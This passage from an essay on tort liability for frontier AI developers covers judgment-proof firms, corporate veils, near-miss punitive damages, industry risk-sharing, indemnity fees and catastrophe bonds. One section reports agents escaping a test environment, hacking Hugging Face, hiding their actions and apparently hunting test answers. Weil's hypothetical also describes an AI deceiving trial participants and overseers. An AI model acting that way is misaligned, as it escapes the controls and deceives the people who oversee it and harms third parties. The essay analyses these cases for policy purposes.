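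The next table gives the regime that companies of different sizes would choose.

| Company's assets | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts require the advanced regime | Negligence, if courts require the comprehensive regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1–4 billion | Basic | Basic | Basic |
| $4–8 billion | Basic | Advanced | Basic |
| $8–30 billion | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced |
| $30–37.5 billion | Advanced | Advanced | Comprehensive |
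| More than $37.5 billion | Comprehensive | Advanced | Comprehensive |

Negligence law therefore improves safety only when a company's assets fall within a certain range, which depends on how much care courts require. A court gets more safety from the $5 billion company by requiring less of it. But if the court requires equally little of a company with $50 billion, that company adopts only the advanced regime, whereas strict liability would have led it to choose the comprehensive one.

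So far the company has known exactly what a court would require. In Ramakrishnan's argument it is less certain, and each precaution improves its chance of persuading a jury that it was careful. Suppose a jury would certainly find the company careless if it had kept the basic regime. The advanced regime is then worth its price only if it gives the company more than a 60% chance of winning, and the comprehensive regime isn't worth its price even if it guarantees a win. A 60% chance seems optimistic after a $200 billion disaster. Ramakrishnan himself describes the developer's chance of winning under his malfunction rule as small.

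His argument works much better for precautions that make a disaster smaller than for those that make it less likely. He imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage with the first release and $5 trillion with the second, which is more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to choose the safer release, since either disaster would ruin it.

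Suppose the developer has $500 billion and would earn an extra $200 million from the more dangerous release. A 1% chance of losing everything costs it $5 billion on average. Under negligence, the safer release is worth the lost $200 million if it raises the developer's chance of winning in court by more than four percentage points. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers could make this argument to its managers. Under strict liability, they could not tell managers that following best practice would protect the company from bankruptcy.

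*On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) disputes Shavell's ranking of the two rules. It shows that strict liability can produce more care than negligence if care costs money, whereas Shavell treated care as effort. Shavell did notice that money spent on care leaves less for victims to collect. This makes care slightly cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt, because it would lose that money in a disaster anyway. He left the effect out as unimportant, and he seems to be right for rare disasters. In Ramakrishnan's example, the effect changes the $5 billion company's total cost by less than $300,000 under any of the regimes.

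Neither rule would stop the $5 billion company from releasing the model if the release would earn it $100 million before safety costs and damages, although even the safest version would cost society $400 million. Victims would also recover little under either rule. Under strict liability, they would share at most $5 billion, or two and a half cents for each dollar they had lost. If the company met the negligence standard, they would get nothing.

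### What today's developers could pay

The largest developers have far more than $5 billion. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether frontier developers could pay a sudden $20 billion bill, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the answer.

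Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly have paid. Each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout was much less sure about the startups. OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and reportedly lost $5 billion. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year. Both might have raised the money from investors, but he thought investors could just as easily panic and push either company into bankruptcy.

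Those figures date from 2025 or earlier, and both companies have grown a lot since. OpenAI's revenue was close to $70 billion a year in September 2026, according to unnamed sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion a year by the end of July, according to one source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. If these reports are right, $20 billion is less than a third of a year's revenue for either company. Developing and running models uses up a great deal of that revenue, but both companies are now much more likely to survive a $20 billion bill.

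But a $20 billion bill is small compared with the disasters that worry advocates of strict liability. Trout based the figure on what insurers can cover, not on how much harm AI might do. A $200 billion judgment could consume most of the net assets of even a very large technology company. The $1 trillion in damages for the engineered virus described earlier would exceed the assets of Alphabet or Meta, which are in the hundreds of billions.

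In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*. That is enough to cover even this harm on paper, but nobody could collect $1.4 trillion from the company. A valuation takes the price that some investors will pay for a small part of a company and applies it to the whole. They pay that price because they expect large profits, and a disaster can destroy that expectation in a day.

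Suppose a developer valued at $1 trillion causes $200 billion of damage. Customers leave, and the government suspends the developer's best model. Many of its researchers join rivals, which they can do in California because noncompete agreements are generally void there. Investors now value the business at $90 billion. Its lenders have first claim on the data centers and take $50 billion. The victims share the remaining $40 billion, or 20 cents for each dollar of damage.

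The company can't close that gap by selling new shares, because the money would go to the victims and the new investors would get little in return. If the damage were $20 billion and the business were still worth $500 billion, investors would buy the shares, since paying the victims would save a valuable company.

A company's valuation affects its incentives more than its victims' compensation, so a highly valued developer could have good reason to be careful and still be unable to pay for a disaster. The owners in this example lose nearly everything, even though the victims collect only $40 billion. In Ramakrishnan's example, a company chooses the comprehensive regime once it has more than $37.5 billion to lose. If its owners expect a disaster to cost them hundreds of billions of dollars in future profits, they have reason to choose that regime even if the company holds little cash. Trout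 similarly criticizes the standard model for counting only a company's present assets.

That reasoning is less reassuring when a company fears falling behind. Suppose a startup believes that delaying a model for further tests carries a 30% risk of losing its investors and failing, while releasing it now carries a 1% risk of a ruinous disaster. If the startup cares only about survival, it will release the model now. Trout thinks such pressures distort developers' decisions more than a shortage of assets does. He had expected to conclude the opposite, a view he defended in earlier work and also attributes to Weil.

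He asks readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI each had to keep $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of an accident. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk, who run the companies, would act much differently. This is a guess about two people, although it fits his argument about the race between companies.

### Parents and subsidiaries

Trout considered xAI better able to pay than its revenue suggested, partly because it was backed by Musk, who was then worth about $374 billion. But shareholders generally don't have to pay a company's debts. Musk's money would be available to compensate xAI's victims only if he chose to put more of it into the company or a court held him personally liable.

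This protection, called limited liability, normally also applies when the shareholder is another company. Suppose a parent company with $400 billion places its most dangerous model in a subsidiary with $5 billion. If the subsidiary causes a $200 billion disaster, the parent can lose its $5 billion investment and keep the rest. The subsidiary faces the same choices as the company in Ramakrishnan's example, so under strict liability it will settle for the basic regime.

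A court can sometimes ignore the legal separation between a parent company and its subsidiary and make the parent pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. American courts usually require more than the subsidiary's inability to pay, such as evidence that the parent treated the subsidiary's money as its own. Victims can also sue the parent for what it did itself. If the parent's engineers trained the model and chose its safeguards, the parent would have trouble arguing that it was only a shareholder. It would be better protected if the subsidiary employed its own engineers and made its own decisions, but it would then have to give up control of a very valuable technology.

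A parent company can also spin off a risky business. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Environmental Spinoffs* (2020) describes companies that moved their environmental liabilities into separate firms with too little money to meet them. A company that closes a plant remains responsible for the plant's past pollution, so it has a reason to find a new owner instead.

### Evidence from dangerous industries

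In 1973, Allied Chemical, an American manufacturer, handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small new company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic in the neighborhood. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) reports that the government fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32, and it never paid the fine.

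Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied work that exposed employees to substances that could make them ill many years later. A large company had reason to pass such work to a small one, which might no longer exist when the employees sued. Ringleb and Wiggins used regression, a statistical method that separates the influence of several factors, to study the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980. They linked a change in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial shifts in the rate at which small corporations entered risky industries.

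The timing fits their explanation, but we can't tell from entry figures why anyone founded a particular firm. Part of the explanation doesn't fit AI well. A small chemical firm could disappear during the decades between exposure and illness, whereas the victims of an attack on a hospital would know about it the same day. In both cases, the size of the possible damages still gives companies a reason to separate dangerous work from their other assets.

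Alberini and Austin compared chemical spills from 1987 to 1995 in states that made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up contaminated sites and in states that used negligence. The number of states with strict liability rose from 27 to 40 over that period. The simpler comparisons didn't show that strict liability made spills less serious. The benefit appeared only when Alberini and Austin allowed for the possibility that states with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability.

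They also found signs that companies in strict liability states had moved risky work to smaller firms. This is one of the few direct comparisons between the two rules, and it gives some support to both sides. Strict liability seems to have made spills less severe, but some companies seem to have avoided its full effect. The finding on severity depends heavily on the statistical correction, so neither side should rely on it too much.

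The best evidence on parent companies comes from a 1998 change in liability under Superfund, the federal program that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites whether or not they were careless. Until then, some federal appeals courts held a parent company liable if it controlled a polluting subsidiary or was able to control it. In United States v. Bestfoods, the Supreme Court rejected those tests and held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself. The decision gave parents new protection in some parts of the country but changed little where courts already followed a narrow rule.

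Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference as a natural experiment. In a sample of 6,953 parent companies, they compared plants in the regions where the law had changed with plants elsewhere that belonged to the same parent or used the same chemicals. Over the next five years, the plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic pollution of the ground by 5–9% relative to the others.

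The plants made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing improvements to their production processes, such as modifying equipment. Output and employment barely changed, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution. In Shavell's terms, the plants' care level fell while their activity level stayed about the same. The effect was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay, as his model predicts.

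The 5–9% increase is modest, but it averages over many plants, including those whose subsidiaries could afford to pay for their own pollution. It also came from changing only one part of one rule. But pollution is a routine by-product of manufacturing, and plant managers can estimate what a cleanup will cost. AI developers would have to respond to a small chance of a disaster that may never have happened before, and they may give it less attention.

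Another study found a much larger difference, with each additional layer of companies in a corporate group associated with 39% more toxic emissions, according to Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect, because groups with dirtier businesses may have other reasons to set up more subsidiaries.

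Superfund also shows how little a government can recover from a bankrupt company. Akey and Appel report that the Environmental Protection Agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from the mining company Asarco and $2.1 billion from the chemical maker Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of each claim. Families suing a bankrupt AI developer would have fewer lawyers than the federal government and could not count on recovering a larger share.

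### Reaching beyond the company's assets

A legislature could reverse the Bestfoods approach for AI and make a parent liable for its subsidiary's models. Shavell expects such rules to reduce risk if the parent has its own assets at stake and can control what the subsidiary does. Alphabet would meet both conditions for a subsidiary it owned outright. An outside investor with a small stake in a developer would meet only the first. An investor made liable in this way might sell its shares, but it couldn't order the developer to run another safety test.

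Another option is to require frontier developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. In Ramakrishnan's example, a minimum of $37.5 billion would lead companies under strict liability to choose the comprehensive regime, although a company with only that much still couldn't pay for a $200 billion disaster. Shavell objects that such a rule would exclude some companies that ought to be allowed to operate. A company with $5 billion could easily afford the $200 million of expected harm that remains under the comprehensive regime, but the rule would exclude it. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) compares this approach with compulsory insurance, which can make a company pay in advance for harm it couldn't pay for afterwards.

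Criminal penalties might deter a manager who expects to keep his savings if the company goes bankrupt, because he could still go to prison. Shavell notes that such penalties are costly to impose. Prosecutors would also have to prove what a manager knew or intended, which is difficult when hundreds of people have worked on a model.

Regulation avoids the problem of limited assets more directly. If a regulator required the comprehensive regime before release, the $5 billion company would have to spend the $200 million or keep its model off the market. But the regulator would need to know that this was the right regime, which is the difficulty Weil raises. And a company that complied would still pay nothing for the remaining risk. If the release would earn it $300 million before safety costs, it would release the model and make $100 million, even though the remaining risk would impose $200 million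 of expected harm on society.

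## Charging developers for harms no court could collect

Four proposals would charge for the risk that a developer causes more harm than its assets could cover. One would add the expected cost of that harm to the damages for smaller accidents, another would bill the developer's rivals, a third would collect a fee before training begins, and a fourth would pay investors to take on the loss.

### Punitive damages for near misses

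Weil calls a risk uninsurable when the harm would be so large that no insurer could cover it and no court could collect damages for it. Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to sue. A disaster that killed a million people would also qualify, because the damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any insurance policy. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he put the largest policies at about $10 billion.

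Weil's solution relies on near misses, which are incidents that cause harm small enough to compensate but show a risk of far greater harm. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from the people in charge. A hundred participants fall ill, each suffering $100,000 of harm. The company was lucky that the system's goal was only to finish a trial. If a jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion, so each of the hundred would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

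That sum covers the full expected harm only if the near miss was certain to happen. Let q be the chance that a decision leads to a catastrophe of size H, and p the chance that it leads to a near miss. The expected harm is qH, but the company pays only if the near miss happens, so the damages must be qH/p. If q is 1 in 100,000, H is $10 trillion and p is 1%, the expected harm is $100 million and the damages are $10 billion. If the near miss in the clinical trial had only a 10% chance, the damages should be $20 billion instead of $2 billion.

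Before frontier AI existed, Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, had already argued that if a company escapes liability for three out of every four injuries, it should pay four times the damages for the other one.

Dividing by p can produce enormous awards. The table gives the damages for one near miss if the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion.

| Chance of catastrophe | Near miss has a 10% chance | Near miss has a 1% chance | Near miss has a 0.1% chance |
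|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |

Most of the sums in the bottom row are larger than any developer could pay, so the judgment-proof problem returns. The method works best when a catastrophe is very unlikely or near misses are common, and worst for the most dangerous models. Weil accepts that a near miss with a 50% chance of becoming a catastrophe would lead to an award too large to collect.

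### What the law would have to allow

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks few victims of AI could prove. He would drop that requirement and let juries count harm that never happened, though he admits in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that the second change has no precedent. State courts have the power to make both changes, but they couldn't easily make them for AI alone. He doesn't expect them to try, since they never adopted Polinsky and Shavell's argument either. Legislatures could act instead, but he told AXRP that when they rewrite liability rules, they almost always make it harder to sue.

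The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would be constitutional. In the clinical trial, the ratio is 200 to 1. A limit of nine to one would cut the punitive damages from $2 billion to $90 million.

The Court has sometimes let juries consider harm that could have happened but didn't. In TXO v. Alliance (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, and several justices reasoned that the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and its potential victim was a party to the lawsuit. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and a lawsuit over an AI near miss would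 leave out nearly everyone a catastrophe would hurt.

Weil hopes a statute would give companies the fair warning the Constitution requires. That might justify a higher ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, but it doesn't obviously resolve the problem raised by *Philip Morris*. A legislature might do better to have the state collect the money as a civil penalty, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

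### How a jury would estimate the risk

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) suggests a method for estimating q. Experts would list the ways the model could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would use tests to estimate how likely the model is to be capable of it, and how likely the model would be to do it if it were capable. If the first probability is 1 in 100 and the second is 1 in 1,000, that route has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Adding up the expected harm from every route on the list gives a minimum, because the experts may have missed some.

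The jury would have to judge the risk as it looked when the company trained or released the model. This weakens Weil's argument that a jury, unlike a regulator, can learn from the model's failure, since he also says the experts shouldn't raise their estimates because of that failure. His partial answer is that a failure can reveal what the company should have known beforehand.

The value of H is also hard to set because, in almost every state, a dead person's relatives can sue for their own losses, but nobody can sue for what the life was worth to the person who died. If a court applied that rule literally, the damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero. Weil doubts that any court would do this, but he wants legislatures to change the rule.

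He doesn't think juries need to be accurate, because companies respond to the damages they expect, and random errors matter little as long as juries aren't biased in one direction. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, is less confident. He expects the estimates to be improvised and to vary widely, and he suspects that a company might find spending on good lawyers a safer investment than spending on safety. The $10 billion award, based on a risk of 1 in 100,000, would become $100 billion if one expert put the risk at 1 in 10,000, or $1 billion if another put it at 1 in a million.

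Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk. This is true, but a rough estimate is enough for some policies. A regulator that requires developers to test dangerous models on isolated computers only has to decide that the risk justifies the cost. A jury would have to estimate the risk as a number, and the award would be proportional to that number.

### Catastrophes without a warning

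Near-miss damages can't influence a developer that expects no near misses. Weil points out that they can work even if no near miss happens, provided that developers think one would probably come before a catastrophe. But a model might behave well until it could do enormous damage. Weil accepts that his method would fail for such risks, and he told AXRP that he doesn't know how common they are.

A developer could also prevent small incidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose a company faces a 1% chance of a near miss and installs a filter that stops its model from committing minor thefts. The filter cuts the chance of a near miss to 0.5% but leaves the chance of a catastrophe unchanged. If the jury notices the drop, it doubles the damages to $20 billion, and the company's expected payment remains $100 million. If the jury still assumes a 1% chance, the expected payment falls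 to $50 million. If the filter prevents every near miss, the company pays nothing.

Weil's full formula tries to discourage this. Each plaintiff would receive

N × (C<sub>P</sub>/C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub>/E<sub>A</sub>).

Here N is the expected harm that no court could collect, which is qH in the simpler version. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total compensable harm the company should have expected to cause. When near misses are rarer, C<sub>T</sub> is smaller and the award is larger, which is also the effect of dividing by p.

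The last fraction depends on how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected with the larger danger. If precautions that halve the risk of such an injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, E<sub>P</sub> is 1. If they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, E<sub>P</sub> is 0.2. E<sub>A</sub> is the average for all the injuries the system might cause. The company therefore pays more for an incident that shares a cause with the catastrophe, which gives it a reason to fix that cause. But as Weil acknowledges, the company still pays nothing if it has eliminated every incident that someone could sue over.

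### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental agents when they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to attack the company. About 700 agents took part and tried to hide what they had done, according to reports by two research organizations cited in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

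Hugging Face could have sued for the cost of investigating the attack and repairing its systems. That cost was probably modest for either company. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported that the agents reached only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests.

Instead of suing, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing (TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026)). Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. OpenAI later tried to invest $100 million in Hugging Face, but the talks failed and Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI*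 (2026).

Weil's rule would have given Hugging Face a much stronger reason to sue, because the company could have won far more than the cost of its repairs. But a victim that hopes to do business with a developer might still settle for much less than a jury would award.

The attack showed that agents could leave a test environment and harm a third party to pursue their own aims. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". In August, the company wrote that without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed" (Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026)). It is harder to say how much larger the damage could have been. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the answers to their test. An expert for OpenAI could argue that such agents had no reason to attack a power grid, and an expert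 for the victims could answer that agents willing to commit a crime for a test score might do worse for a more important goal.

Suppose the jury accepts that the testing carried a 1% chance of a near miss, and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The damages are $100 million if it believes OpenAI's expert that the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10 million, and $100 billion if it believes the victims' expert that the chance was 1 in 10,000.

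The 1% figure may also be far too low. California says OpenAI told the state's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these incidents were attacks on outsiders. Each award should be only a small part of the total if a company could expect dozens of lawsuits over such incidents, but if just one victim in 80 sued, that victim's award would have to make up for the other 79.

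The suits over the attack don't require a court to decide any of this. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. It wants a court order to stop the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. LASST says it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit, which OpenAI says is "completely without merit".

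California's suit, filed on 16 November, comes closer to Weil's idea. The attorney general calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, partly because it could put critical infrastructure at risk, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That claim rests largely on harm that hasn't happened, but the state isn't asking for money in proportion to the risk. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, it wants changes to OpenAI's testing, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Eighty violations by each of the two named defendants would bring $400,000 in penalties. A court could count many more, but the changes to testing would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

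Punitive damages might have been possible even under existing law. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards (Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). If Hugging Face had sued and proved this, a jury could have found OpenAI reckless. The victim of a later attack would have an easier time proving recklessness, because California alleges that another agent escaped on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, and that the training run continued for two hours after the company's systems detected the problem.

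### Making rivals share the bill

When an American home insurer goes bankrupt, a state guaranty association pays its policyholders' claims and collects the money from other insurers in the state. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for frontier developers. If one of them caused more damage than it could pay for, the others would have to pay the rest, with riskier companies owing larger shares.

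The developer with $5 billion in the earlier example saved $190 million by choosing basic precautions, which left a 1% risk of a $200 billion disaster. Friedman's rule wouldn't change its choice, but its rivals would owe $195 billion of the damages if the disaster happened. If the developer took comprehensive precautions, the risk would fall to 0.1% and the rivals' expected bill would fall by almost $1.8 billion. The rivals could pay the $190 million themselves and still gain. A rival that owed 40% of the bill could even pay it alone, because its expected bill would fall by about $700 million.

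The rivals would also need a way to make the developer accept their oversight. Friedman expects companies to negotiate agreements on safety practices and outside audits, and to share tools for controlling their models. They might also insure one another and charge riskier members more, as many large law firms do. These arrangements are plausible among companies that want to cooperate, but a developer that thinks it is about to overtake the others has good reason to keep their inspectors out, and Friedman's rule gives them no power to require inspections. State guaranty associations face less of this problem because state regulators supervise every insurer.

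The formula for dividing the bill could also weaken the incentive. Friedman suggests basing it on a company's computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. These mostly measure size, so a developer that doubled its spending on safety would owe the same share as before unless the formula also accounted for precautions.

Friedman notes that companies have less incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss, a problem called moral hazard. The simplest remedy is to make the responsible company spend everything it has before its rivals pay. But he worries that this could destroy a company close to an important safety discovery, or let a less careful competitor buy its technology. He therefore considers letting the rivals step in earlier, perhaps with a loan that the company must repay. Any company that expected a rescue would then have less reason to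 fear a disaster, and every developer would claim that it deserved to be rescued.

Even the whole industry has limited assets. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID cost the United States $16 trillion, more than any group of AI companies could pay. When a reader suggested joint liability, Weil answered that it would increase the largest harm anyone could compensate by less than a factor of ten. A catastrophe might also reduce the value of every developer at once if governments suspended similar models or investors abandoned the industry.

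Friedman acknowledges that the rivals also owe nothing unless a court first holds the responsible company liable. Under negligence law, they would therefore owe nothing if that company had taken reasonable care.

### A fee set by surveying experts

Trout would charge developers before anything went wrong. Anyone using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join a government indemnity program and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover the losses from a disaster. He reasons that the government would probably have to help the victims anyway.

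A government agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and experts would estimate the probability. If they put the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 1 in 100,000, the fee would be $100 million. Weil's damages would cost the company the same amount on average, but it would face a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The company would owe the fee even if no near miss occurred, and could pay it even if it were worth far less than $10 billion. If the company halved the risk and the experts recognized this, the fee would fall by $50 million.

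The government knows less about the models than the developers do, and the developers would save money by understating the danger. Trout proposes addressing this with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer it. Experts earn more for answers that prove more common than the group predicted.

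Suppose the government asks 100 experts whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster within five years. On average, they predict that 25% of the group will say yes, but 40% do. Each answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share.

| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25% | 40% | ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 |
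| No | 75% | 60% | ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 |

Experts who said yes therefore earn more than those who said no. (Prelec's method uses a geometric average of the predictions, and it also rewards experts for predicting accurately.)

Honesty pays because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen worrying test results will suspect that some of her colleagues have seen similar ones, so she expects more people to say "yes" than her unworried colleagues do. She therefore thinks the average prediction will be too low, which makes "yes" her best answer. The same reasoning leads an expert who has seen nothing worrying to answer "no". The government can pay them both without ever finding out who was right, which is useful when the question is about a disaster that may never happen.

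The method works only if each expert believes that most of the others will be honest. Trout would therefore make sure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers, and would fine anyone who colluded. He would also either raise the rewards until they outweighed the savings from a lower fee, or ignore a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Ignoring those answers would remove the developer's reason to understate the risk, but would give it a reason to exaggerate, because high estimates would raise its rivals' fees.

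A more basic weakness is that the method rewards experts for saying what they believe, not for being right. If nearly all of them share a mistaken view, their honest answers will produce the wrong fee. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The fee's design also affects whether developers have a reason to be careful. American nuclear operators have paid for a government indemnity according to each plant's maximum power, so the fee gave them no reason to run the plant more safely. Trout wants to avoid this, but he recommends basing the AI fee on the amount of computing used in training. Unless the survey also covered each developer's precautions, a careful company would pay the same as a careless one with an equally large model. A developer could also pay the fee for a training run and then neglect to monitor the finished model. This neglect would affect only its later fees,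 and only if the experts heard about it.

Trout would spend part of the money on safety research, using a matching formula called quadratic financing. The formula adds the square roots of the contributions to a project, then squares the sum to set the project's total funding. If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing. Developers would therefore gain most by supporting research that several of them need, though one company could cheat by posing as several.

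Trout describes the program as a kind of tax on risk, but Weil thinks nobody can measure that risk well enough in advance. Trout trusts a well-designed survey more than a jury to estimate it. Neither method would make a developer pay enough for a danger that most experts had overlooked.

### Selling the risk to investors

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. The investors put up money, which a separate company holds in safe assets, and receive regular payments called a coupon. If a specified disaster happens before the bond expires, they lose some or all of their money; otherwise, they get it back. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes similar bonds for AI, with the developer paying the coupon and the investors' money going toward the damage if a disaster happens.

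The likely buyers are hedge funds and funds that specialize in insurance risks. Catastrophe bonds normally help these investors spread their risks, because hurricanes have little to do with share prices. But an AI disaster would probably also cause AI shares to fall, so an investor who owned both the bonds and the shares would lose money on both. The proposal suggests that buyers could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

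The contract must also state exactly what counts as a disaster. A bond that pays only after a court awards damages would be fairly accurate, but victims might wait years. One that pays when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining control of a certain amount of resources, would be faster but might pay for the wrong events. A third kind would pay when AI losses across the industry reached a set total, which would avoid disputes over which company was responsible but weaken each company's reason to be careful. The attack on Hugging Face might have triggered a bond that covered unauthorized access to another company's systems, but it would not have triggered one that required an award of damages.

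To reward safety, the proposal would raise or lower the coupon on each developer's bond according to an independent index of the developer's precautions. Without the index, a bond could make a developer less careful, because investors would bear part of its losses.

The proposal estimates an expected loss of 2% of the investors' money each year. Investors demand extra return for an unfamiliar risk, so the proposal adds a premium of four to six times the expected loss, which brings the coupon to 10–14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could raise $350 million to $500 million. The market might reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if governments made the bonds compulsory, more developers joined and investors grew more confident.

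These sums are far too small to cover harms whose damages no court could collect. Even $5 billion would cover only 2.5% of a $200 billion disaster, and $500 million would cover less than half of the $1.3 billion that a jury might award the families of 130 hospital patients.

The bonds would also cost a developer five to seven times the loss it expected them to cover. A company that can escape its largest debts through bankruptcy has little reason to pay that price voluntarily. According to the proposal, investors' refusal to buy the bonds at a plausible price would suggest that the risk was greater than developers had assumed. But investors might also refuse because they didn't understand the risk or already owned too many AI shares.

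### What each proposal needs

| Proposal | Court | Statute | Estimate of probability | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss damages | Must hold the developer liable for the smaller harm | Probably needed, since Weil doubts that courts will change the rules themselves | A jury estimates the chance of catastrophe | Not needed |
| Shared residual liability | Must hold the responsible company liable | Needed | A formula estimates how risky each company is compared with the others | Not needed |
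| State indemnity | Not needed to collect the fee | Needed | Experts estimate the chance of disaster in a survey | Not needed |
| Catastrophe bonds | Needed only if the bond pays after a court award | Needed only to make the bonds compulsory | Investors and a safety index set the price | Needed |

Developers could issue catastrophe bonds now, but the bonds would raise the least money. State indemnity would take the most work to set up, but it is the only one of the four options that could charge a developer for a catastrophe whose damage far exceeded the industry's assets, without a near miss having to happen first. The government might also be able to compensate the victims, unless the catastrophe left it unable to function.

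## Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Weil and Henson would require frontier developers to buy liability insurance, and the premiums could make developers pay in advance for disasters costing billions of dollars. American nuclear operators have worked under a compulsory insurance scheme since 1957, and some writers want AI law to copy it.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that insurance is unlikely to make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others unless they are also liable for those costs. A company that never expects to pay its victims has little reason to insure itself against their claims. The paper is a set of comments on the work of a California group that suggested in 2025 that insurance alone could be enough.

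### How a premium changes the developer's choice

The company in Ramakrishnan's example has $5 billion and could cause a $200 billion disaster. It chooses the basic safety regime because it can't lose more than it has. Suppose the law makes it insure the full $200 billion, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium is $2 billion under the basic regime, where the chance of disaster is 1%, and $200 million under the comprehensive regime, where the chance is 0.1%.

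The table adds the premium to the cost of each regime. It also shows a $16 billion policy, about what the American nuclear scheme provides, assuming the law caps the company's liability at that amount.

| Safety regime | Cost of precautions ($ million) | Premium for $200 billion of cover | Total cost | Premium for $16 billion of cover | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 320 | 320 |
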